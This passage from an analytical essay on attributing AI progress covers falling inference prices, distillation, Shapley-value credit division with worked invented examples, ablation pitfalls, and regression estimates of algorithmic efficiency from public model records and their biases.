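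The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, rather than only the best value at each date, the GPQA rate after removing hardware was 0.85× (interval 0.43× to 1.7×), meaning that a given score became slightly more expensive. They argue that many developers optimise for speed or for other abilities, so the full set is a weaker guide to what is technically possible. Even so, the 3× rate describes the best-value models, not the typical one. Forecasters have started to use the 3× figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress, while noting that it is much lower than other measures.

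The same data can also show how quickly scores improve at a fixed price. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, holding the price constant cuts the yearly improvement by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the study's logit scale. But for the seven models that set new records, holding the price constant doesn't change the yearly improvement, so the result depends on which models are included.

On Mock AIME, holding the price constant lowers the trend only from 2.6 to 2.2, or about 15%, while Ord attributes 92% of the gain on that benchmark to more tokens. These results may not conflict, because Ord compares two models from one company and counts tokens, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow many models and count dollars. When tokens get cheaper, a model can reason for longer at the same price, so progress that Ord would attribute to more tokens can appear in the price study as progress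 at no extra cost.

Although a given level of performance has become cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a similar split across the wider market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or only about 2.1-fold. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach each score, which probably explains much of the difference from Roodman's 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased their token use faster than tokens became cheaper. Zhu also found that excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking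 of models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. An estimate of the price trend can therefore be badly wrong even when the benchmarks rank the models correctly.

### Distillation

Distillation makes it hard to attribute a fall in price to any one factor. Suppose a large model reasons for 20,000 tokens on each of a million problems, and a developer trains a small model on the solutions. The small model may then reach the large one's score with fewer and cheaper tokens. In a price study, this appears as a gain in run-time efficiency. But the gain came from the large model's training, its run-time reasoning, the solutions this produced and the small model's training on them, and the small model's architecture may have contributed nothing.

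The size of the gain depends on how much of the teacher's training compute is counted toward the student. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If BERT took 100 units of compute to train, DistilBERT took 3, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. If all of BERT's training is counted toward DistilBERT, the total is 103 units and there is no saving in training. If ten such students share one teacher, each accounts for 13 units and the gain is 7.7-fold.

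Distillation may also help explain why prices fall fastest for strong performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs could explain the difference, but their data can't separate the two effects. A developer could separate them by training the small model with and without the teacher's outputs and recording the compute used to produce those outputs. Outsiders often don't know which model was the teacher, or whether there was one.

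## Dividing credit when the factors depend on each other

In distillation, several factors can together produce a single fall in price. If removing any one of them would undo most of the saving, an analyst could credit nearly all of it to whichever factor they removed. The same problem arises whenever one improvement makes another more valuable.

The following example uses invented scores to show how much the answers can differ. Suppose a developer replaces an old system with one that has a new prior (P), a new run-time inference method (I) and a new training method (T), and tests every combination of old and new components.

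| New factors | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| P | 30 |
| I | 24 |
| T | 28 |
| P and I | 40 |
| P and T | 50 |
| I and T | 36 |
| P, I and T | 80 |

The new system scores 60 points more than the old one. If the developer adds each new part to the old system by itself, the new prior raises the score by 10 points, the new inference method by 4 and the new training method by 8. Those gains add up to only 22 points. If the developer instead starts from the new system and puts back one old part at a time, the old prior lowers the score by 44 points, the old inference method by 30 and the old training method by 40. Those losses add up to 114 points, almost twice the actual improvement.

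A factor's first-in contribution is what it adds to the old system when nothing else has changed. Its last-in contribution is what the new system loses without it. Ablations usually measure last-in contributions. For example, DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero play a match with its search switched off.

### Complements and substitutes

Two factors are complements if their joint gain is more than the sum of their separate gains, and substitutes if it is less. The interaction is the joint gain minus that sum. For the new prior and the new training method, it is 30 − 10 − 8 = 12 points, so they are complements. A complement contributes more when added last than when added first, and a substitute contributes less.

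The extreme case of substitutes is two copies of the same thing. In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016) studied a competition for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. They measured how many problems a set of solvers could solve if the best solver were used for each problem. Two near-identical entries, Riss and Riss.1, each solved 172 of the 300 problems in one track. Removing either one from the full set did not change the number of problems solved, so both had a last-in contribution of zero.

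Milder cases of this dependence occur in language models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that decides which earlier tokens matter. QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, and Selective Attention learns to give distracting tokens less weight. The table shows average scores on 12 benchmarks.

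| | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.29 | 49.89 |
| QK-Norm | 48.82 | 51.29 |
| Selective Attention | 48.74 | 50.97 |
| Both | 48.52 | 51.08 |

At both sizes, the two changes together did worse than QK-Norm alone. The interaction is −0.75 points for the smaller model and −1.29 for the larger one. These results are suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller baseline's score had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. An interaction combines the noise of four scores, so −0.75 is about two standard deviations from zero. Each larger model had only one run, and a baseline that scored low by chance would exaggerate the effect.

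### When single gains multiply to too much

In retraining experiments, Gundlach and colleagues compared the efficiency gains from single components with the gain from all of them together. Four components distinguish their Modern Transformer from their Retro Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains from these four gives a predicted gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they included the switch from LSTMs, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

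These two gaps are the same one. The 21.7× includes the 3.55×, which leaves about 6.1× for the switch from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Dividing the measured 7.9× by 1.33 gives nearly the same figure, 5.9×. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from the four small components, so the larger figures don't show that the switch to Transformers interacted with those components.

Because Gundlach and colleagues measured each component by reverting it in the modern design, the fact that the combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains suggests that the components are complements rather than substitutes. Their explanation fits this. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, one old component may do more damage in a modern network than it did among other old components. A direct test would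 add each new component by itself to the Retro Transformer. If the components are complements, those gains should multiply to less than 1.33×.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on how the combined gain is measured. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

For their history of progress, Gundlach and colleagues shrank the logarithms of the separate gains by the same factor, so that the gains multiplied to the measured total. This reduces the 1.44× gain from rotary position encoding to about 1.09×. The rule still bases each component's share only on the gain from adding that component last.

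### The Shapley value

The best-known way to use all the combinations comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide it. Imagine adding the factors to the old system one at a time, and crediting each with the improvement it brings when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, takes the average over all possible orders. For factor i out of n, it is

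φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(factors before i, plus i) − v(factors before i)]

Here v is the system's score with the listed factors new and the rest old, and the sum runs over all n! orders. With three factors there are six:

| Order of arrival | Credit to P | Credit to I | Credit to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, I, T | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| P, T, I | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| I, P, T | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| I, T, P | 44 | 4 | 12 |
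| T, P, I | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| T, I, P | 44 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 24.3 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Each row adds up to 60, and so do the averages. Each factor is added first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second in the rest, and its average includes its contributions from all of them.

The result is the same if each factor keeps its own first-in gain and gets an equal share of every interaction it is part of. The pairwise interactions are 6 points (P and I), 12 (P and T) and 4 (I and T), which leaves 16 points that appear only when all three factors are new. The prior gets 10 + 6/2 + 12/2 + 16/3, which is again 24.3.

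The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Fréchette and colleagues set out for algorithms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Dummy player: a factor that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two factors that make the same difference to every combination get equal shares.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two tests, a factor's share is the sum of its shares on each test.

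Symmetry gives the two Riss solvers more sensible credit than removing them one at a time does. Each gets a Shapley value of about 6.9 problems, because either would be useful in a smaller set that lacked the other. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applies the same averaging to a fitted formula instead of experiments.

A Shapley value divides a gain that has already happened. It doesn't predict what the gain would have been if one factor had stopped improving. In the invented example, the score with a new prior, new inference and old training is 40, a gain of only 20 points. Subtracting the training method's Shapley value of 21.3 from the total gain of 60 gives 38.7, almost twice the true figure. When the factors are substitutes, this subtraction underestimates the gain, because the remaining factor makes up for much of what is missing.

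Giving every order equal weight is also a choice. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) argue that it is unfair to older algorithms, and they average only over orders that match the dates of invention. In a simplified version of their example, algorithm A solves two problems, B solves only the first, and C solves only the second. The ordinary Shapley values are 1 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. If B and C were invented before A, the temporal version gives them 1 each and A nothing, because both problems had already been solved by then.

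The choice between the ordinary and temporal Shapley values changes which version of quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, gets the most credit. The ordinary value ranks the fastest version, from 2009, first. The temporal value ranks a 1961 version first because that version made the biggest improvement on what existed at the time, and it ranks the 2009 version in the middle.

Dividing credit by the order in which methods appeared makes sense for substitutes, where an early method can do most of what a later one does. With complements, it favours whichever came last. If the new prior came first, followed by the new inference method and then the new training method, training would get 40 of the 60 points. If training came first and the prior last, training would get only 8. The finished system is the same in both cases, so a factor's temporal share doesn't measure how much the system relies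 on it.

### How the scale changes the answer

Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the percentage shares unchanged, but switching to a logarithmic scale changes them, because a rise from 20 to 30 then counts for more than a rise from 70 to 80. Analysts who measure progress in compute-equivalent gains normally use logarithms, while those who report benchmark results usually use points. If the invented scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, analysts could also use the logarithm of the error rate. The first three columns of figures below show Shapley shares, and the last two compare the summed contributions with the total gain.

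| Scale | Prior | Inference | Training | First-in total | Last-in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 41% | 24% | 36% | 37% | 190% |
| Logarithm of the score | 42% | 22% | 36% | 67% | 142% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 38% | 27% | 35% | 21% | 229% |

Changing the scale moves the shares by only a few percentage points here, but it greatly changes the apparent amount of interaction. Adding the factors separately explains two thirds of the gain on the logarithm of the score, but about a fifth on the logarithm of the error rate.

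Measuring gains on a different scale can turn complements into substitutes. Suppose a system scores 20, either of two changes alone raises the score to 40, and both together raise it to 70. In points, each change adds 20 and both together add 50, which is more than the sum of 40, so they are complements. As multipliers, each change doubles the score, but both together multiply it by 3.5 rather than 4, so they are substitutes. The choice of scale also mattered in the factorial study of training recipes and text, where benchmark scores were nearly additive but compute gains did not simply multiply.

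The right scale depends on what an analyst wants to know. Compute multipliers are natural if a developer wants to save compute, while points are better if each extra correct answer has the same value to a user. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives a favoured factor the largest share.

### Gains that disappear in another codebase

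A new component's effect can also depend on things its inventors never considered as factors, including the code, the optimiser and the task. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one Google codebase and compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

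The changes that helped were mostly of three kinds. Some were small, such as a new activation function. Others made the model larger or slower. Researchers had developed the rest, including mixture-of-experts designs, in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used.

Results also varied between tasks. Transparent attention, which adds connections between layers, slightly improved a model trained only to translate English into German. The same change lowered the average score of a model pretrained on web text from about 71 to 54 on a set of language-understanding tests.

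Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code for errors that might explain the failures, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. To test whether poor settings had caused the failures, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the standard model's 2.182. They concluded that changes to the Transformer often do not carry over between implementations and applications.

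If a component's benefit depends on the codebase, its published gain measures only what it added to the rest of its inventors' own system, and may not apply to other systems. However, some of the original gains may have come from poorly tuned baselines, as Melis and colleagues found in LSTM comparisons. Narang and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Zhao and colleagues updated earlier work by testing 19 newer modifications, or combinations of them, on a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the same data and settings. Only two produced gains that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds tried, so its benefit depended on the size of the network or on the shared training settings.

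Another modification, HyperConnections, lowered the score by 2 points even though its inventors had reported gains. Their version mixed information at both the input and the output of each layer, but Zhao and colleagues' shared code allowed mixing only at the output, so the result is weak evidence about the full design.

### What to report instead of one percentage

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list failure to identify the sources of gains as one of four common faults in machine-learning papers. They complain that researchers often introduce many changes at once without proper ablations, when sometimes only one change produced the improvement. This misleads readers into thinking every change is necessary. But they warn that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method.

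The invented system shows why an ablation may not be enough. A standard ablation table would list losses of 44, 30 and 40 points. A reader couldn't tell from those figures that the new inference method adds only 4 points to the old system. If two factors were perfect substitutes, the table would list a loss of zero for each, and a reader might conclude that neither was useful.

When there are only a few factors, publishing the full table of scores is most useful. Readers can then calculate shares by whatever rule they prefer, and developers can look up the first-in contributions when deciding which upgrade to make first, or the last-in contributions when simplifying the finished system.

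A short summary can give each factor's contribution as a range, from when it is added first to when it is added last: 10 to 44 points for the prior, 4 to 30 for inference and 8 to 40 for training. If some factors are complements and others are substitutes, a factor may contribute least or most when added in the middle, so the range should cover those cases too. The summary should also give the share from interactions, which is 38 of the 60 points (22 from pairs of factors and 16 from all three together). It can include a Shapley value as well, with its scale and the set of orders it averages over.

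As the number of changes grows, the full table soon takes too much compute to fill in. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, and one run of Zhao and colleagues' smaller model took about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerators, so the full table would keep one such machine busy for almost two years. Adding each change to the old system and removing each from the new one takes only 22 runs, including the old and new systems themselves, or about 15 days. These runs give the first-in and last-in contributions of every change, and changes for which the two differ greatly need further tests. Researchers can estimate Shapley values without running every combination by averaging over a random sample of orders.

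Researchers need more repeat runs to measure an interaction than to measure a single gain. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation is 1.4 points for the difference between two scores, 2 points for an interaction between two factors, and 2.8 points for an interaction among three. Measuring the three-way interaction as precisely as a single difference takes four times as many runs of each combination.

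Some combinations of changes can't be tested because the old code can't run the new model or training fails. The ordinary Shapley value is then undefined unless someone assigns a score to the missing combination. A score of zero may be reasonable if the developer would have had no working system, but it gives a large share of the credit to whichever change makes training possible. It is better to mark the combination as a failure and report the gains that don't depend on it.

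## Estimating contributions from public records of past models

When experiments cost too much, analysts can use outside attribution, which requires each past model's release date, training compute and capability score. Training compute is usually the hardest to get, because many papers don't report it. Analysts can estimate it by counting the operations needed to process one example, then multiplying by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. They can also multiply the length of the run by the number of chips, their peak speed and the utilisation they achieved. When developers didn't report the utilisation, Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30%. If a developer achieved 45%, the true compute is 1.5 times the estimate.

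The records are also incomplete. Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, but only 231 had all the information they needed.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simplest method is to pick a score that an early model achieved and look for later models that reached it with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in a little over seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this result as the requirement halving every 16 months, which is a gain of about 1.7× a year.

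The estimated compute saving from a better design depends heavily on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the saving is small. It may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, which makes the saving look enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach an ImageNet accuracy of 60% halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. The second figure would mean an efficiency gain of about 250,000× a year.

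The same problem is milder for language models. When Ho and colleagues used this method as a check, they found a halving time of 14.9 months for the performance of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, but 5.9 months for GPT-2's.

The highest estimates of the rate of progress come from recent models. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average using Scher's own weights for the levels gives about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

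These figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing result with less compute. A developer catching up can distil the leading model, whose compute doesn't appear in the new model's record. The figures also include gains from post-training. Using only record-setting models probably raises the estimate further, since a model is more likely to set a record if analysts have underestimated its compute.

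When there are few models at each performance level, comparing a single pair can give an absurd rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns of this using GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

### Fitting performance to compute, data and date

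The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models at once, with performance depending on compute, data and release date. Release date doesn't itself affect performance, so its coefficient stands for whatever improved over time that the other terms don't measure.

For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted

accuracy = σ(x) · σ(y)

x = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

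Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and y has the same form as x, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

The ratio of the two slopes gives the rate of progress. With α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154, one year raises x by as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. After refitting the formula to many resamples of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They think Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate partly because AlexNet was an easy target.

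They then used Shapley values to divide the gain in accuracy between pairs of well-known models. Algorithms accounted for about 25% to 70% of the gain, compute for 30% to 55%, and larger datasets for the rest. The algorithms' share was 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a later convolutional network, but 25% between ResNeXt-101 and the still later BiT-L.

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let both of its terms shrink with time:

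L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year · (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the release date and Y₀ a reference year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops the floor E, which they couldn't estimate from the data, and gives each of the three test sets its own A and B.

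With the fitted values β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036, a year of progress reduces the data term as much as multiplying the training text by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. With α = 0.068 and α_year = 0.004, it reduces the parameter term as much as multiplying the model's size by 1.06. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two effects together are equivalent to about 2.6 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues' median estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to the headline rate of 3× a year. Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64× a year, after recalculating it with updated data.

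The data show that models became more efficient, but not whether the improvement came from better use of parameters or better use of text. Neither α_year nor β_year is significantly different from zero, because fits with a high value for one tend to have a low value for the other.

Measured by Shapley values, larger models and datasets contributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in perplexity between two models, depending on the pair, and algorithms contributed the rest. Scaling accounted for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, for example, and algorithms for 19%.

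The same study also supports a larger share for algorithms. Extending the trend gives the 22,000× efficiency gain mentioned earlier, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. The smaller share came from splitting a fall in perplexity between particular models, whereas this one comes from splitting the product of two trends. The 22,000× figure is also an extrapolation, since no models in the dataset show a saving of even 10,000×.

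### What the residual contains

Economists have long worked with a similar quantity. To explain growth in a country's output, they add up the contributions of its measured inputs and attribute the remainder to technology:

growth in output = s · (growth in capital) + (1 − s) · (growth in labour) + residual

where s is capital's share of income. The remainder is called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. Better machines and better management both raise it, and so does any error in measuring capital or labour.

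The time terms in Ho and colleagues' formula have the same weakness. A better architecture, a better optimiser, a longer learning-rate schedule and cleaner text all lower the loss for a given N and D, so their effects end up in the same residual. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate better data from better use of data. Newer models also tend to read longer passages at once during testing, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from this was 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress.

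Analysts can separate a factor from the residual if they know which models use it. Ho and colleagues added a term that applies only to Transformers. The term lowered the predicted loss by 4.6%, which is equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000×. This method works for the Transformer because 103 models in the dataset were Transformers and 127 were not. It would be much harder to apply to a learning-rate schedule that many papers don't describe.

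*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) calculates a residual for useful work instead of loss. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none, on tasks such as revising a report on a company's expansion plans and analysing an A/B test. Tasks took about 8.3% less time for each year later a model was released and, in a separate calculation, about 6% less for each tenfold increase in training compute. Training compute for these models grew roughly sixfold a year, so Merali credited compute with 4.8 percentage points of the yearly 8.3 and algorithms with the remaining 3.5, which the paper calls "effectively the Solow residual of AI production".

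By these figures, compute accounts for 58% of the yearly gain and algorithms for 42%. The paper's discussion gives the same split, but its abstract gives 56% and 44%. This difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty. The compute effect has a p-value of about 0.31, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −4.5 to 14 points a year, wide enough for compute to account for none of the yearly gain or all of it.

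Another problem is that Merali measured the effect of compute without holding release date fixed. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the compute effect may include some of the benefit of the algorithms. More participants wouldn't solve this, and neither does random assignment, which makes the workers comparable across models but doesn't change how the models differ from one another.

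### When compute and time rise together

Including both compute and date in the formula helps only if they don't move together. Suppose a model's score is

score = a · log C + b · t

where C is its training compute as a multiple of the first model's, log is the base-10 logarithm and t is the number of years since the first model. If compute grows steadily, log C = g · t, and

score = (a · g + b) · t

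The records then reveal only the sum a · g + b. Any increase in a can be cancelled by a decrease in b.

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, so g is about 0.6, and that scores rise by 12 points a year. One analyst proposes a = 15 and b = 3, so that compute contributes 9 points a year and algorithms 3. Another proposes a = 5 and b = 9, so that compute contributes 3 and algorithms 9. Both fit every model on the trend perfectly. They differ only for models that are off it:

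| Model | Prediction with a = 15, b = 3 | Prediction with a = 5, b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3, compute on trend (63×) | 36 | 36 |
| Year 3, no more compute than the first model | 9 | 27 |
| Year 0, 63× compute | 27 | 9 |

The disagreement is even greater when expressed in compute. A year of better algorithms adds b points, which would otherwise take 10^(b/a) times as much compute. The first analyst would report an efficiency gain of 1.6× a year and the second a gain of 63×.

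Compute doesn't grow perfectly steadily, so the data contain some information about the split. The more closely log compute is correlated with date, the less information there is. If the correlation is 0.95, the standard error of a is 3.2 times what it would be with no correlation.

The most useful records are of models that break the pattern, such as small models released late and unusually large ones released early. Records of a model family are even more useful if one developer trained it at several sizes with the same data and methods. Its models share algorithms and have nearly the same release date, so the analyst can estimate a directly from differences in their scores, then subtract the effect of compute from the overall trend to get b.

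### Three answers from one dataset

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this approach. Its capability scores use an earlier version of the ECI's scale. The authors, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. With that slope, b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. With no growth in compute, capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 by which the frontier actually rose.

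Changing how k is estimated changes the result a great deal:

| Source of the slope on compute | k | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| Three Llama families, averaged | 0.168 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| All models, fitting compute and date together | about 0.12 | 20× (7× to 40×) |

The estimate in the first row overstates the contribution of compute, for the same reason as Merali's calculation. Newer models have more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line without accounting for date counts the gains from both as gains from compute. The third row accounts for date, but its estimate requires separating the effects of compute and better algorithms, which rose together. The second row avoids both problems but depends on only a few models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and the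 authors don't know why the families differ so much.

They also checked the result without fitting the formula. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands and tracked the models that used successively less compute within each band. In the ten usable bands, gains ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. In a second check, they followed models with about the same training compute and found that capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, compared with 0.3 in the main estimate.

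These checks support rapid progress, but they add less evidence than the number of bands suggests, because neighbouring bands share many models and every band relies on the same compute estimates. The paper describes the checks as less reliable than its main estimate.

### Laboratories choose their compute

Models that break the trend can also be misleading, because developers don't choose their compute at random. Ho and colleagues' formula treats all models from the same year as equally efficient. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that a laboratory may decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its algorithms work in small experiments.

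If the laboratories with the best algorithms also train on the most compute and data, their models do well for both reasons. But the formula includes measurements of only compute and data, so it overestimates their effect and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

The bias could also go the other way. A laboratory with better algorithms may lead the market with a modest training run, while a rival needs a huge one to keep up. Extra data and compute then look less useful than they are, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high.

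Whitfill used simulated losses to measure how large the bias could be, keeping the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' records. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The usual method gave 16.5% when better algorithms tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

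There is some evidence that the real bias is upward. In controlled experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, the exponent β on training data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Since the rate of progress in using data is β_year/β, Whitfill suggests as a first guess that Ho and colleagues overstated this rate about ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would lower the efficiency gain from better use of data from about 2.5× a year to about 1.1×.

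Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.37 and 0.04. In Whitfill's simplified model, where only the amount of data limits performance, the records again fix the sum of β_year and β times the growth rate of data, so raising β to 0.37 must lower β_year. At that value of β, β_year would be zero if datasets grew by about 12% a year. If they grew faster, β_year would be negative, meaning that algorithms had got worse. Language-model datasets have grown much faster than 12% a year.

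Another explanation, from Ho and colleagues, is that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and curves with quite different exponents have similar slopes over much of that range. Whitfill also accepts that the two exponents could differ for many reasons.

Whitfill's criticism applies to nearly every estimate based on public records. One remedy is to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another is to find events that changed a laboratory's compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify, if outsiders could find out about it.

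### How much the published estimates agree

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. The estimates' error bars range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, but most central estimates are between 3× and 20×. Ho's own guess for all of training is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, though Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

Ho believes in severalfold gains each year mainly because different methods all point to them. However, the methods are less independent than they look, because Scher's analysis and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* both use Epoch AI's compute estimates and include many of the same models. An error in those estimates would affect both results.

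A rate of 10× a year would also make DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that their algorithms differ enough to explain this, and suggests that better data and gains that grow with scale make up much of the difference. Karpathy's replication of GPT-2 seven years after the original needed perhaps 22 times fewer operations, which implies far slower progress of about 1.6× a year. The two rates are compatible if GPT-2's performance is an easy target, as AlexNet's was.

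Missing post-training compute is a serious problem for recent estimates. A model's capability score reflects all of its training, but the public compute figure may cover only pretraining. Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and had almost no further training. A new model matches it after 2 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. An analyst who knows only the pretraining figures will report a gain of 5×, but the true gain is 2.5×. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so this error has probably grown.

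Run-time computation causes a similar error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the highest score when a model had several on the same benchmark. If a reasoning model reached that score by writing ten times as many tokens, the formula has no term for the extra computation, so the resulting gain counts as better algorithms.

Developers often keep even pretraining compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. Random errors in these estimates make the relationship between compute and capability look weaker than it is. Because newer models tend to use more compute, a regression that includes release date then attributes some of compute's effect to the date. Noisy compute estimates therefore tend to exaggerate algorithmic progress.

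Undisclosed distillation can also distort the results. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models that its authors believe were distilled. Including them lowered the estimate only from about 6× to 5× a year, but the authors couldn't be sure they had identified every distilled model.

Training aimed at benchmarks can also inflate the residual. To check, the authors compared capability estimates from nine benchmarks that leading laboratories report with estimates from ten that they don't, all from 2024 or later. Estimates from the first group were only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but training on synthetic exam questions could raise scores on both groups without improving models' ordinary work as much.

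More recent work hasn't narrowed the range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates of 3×, 3.5× and 10× a year. Their own calculations use 3×, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. They describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain and ask AI companies to publish their training compute, including what they use for post-training. They cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Public records normally count only the final run, so they would miss a shift of compute towards experiments that make that run more efficient.

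The same paper shows how easily other factors can enter the residual. Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. The 700-fold figure is close to the roughly 600-fold fall in cost that Karpathy reported, much of which came from cheaper and faster chips.

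## Using outside attribution in forecasts

Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ severalfold, but forecasters have to choose a number for their models. Their choice greatly affects how they explain the recent speedup in AI progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

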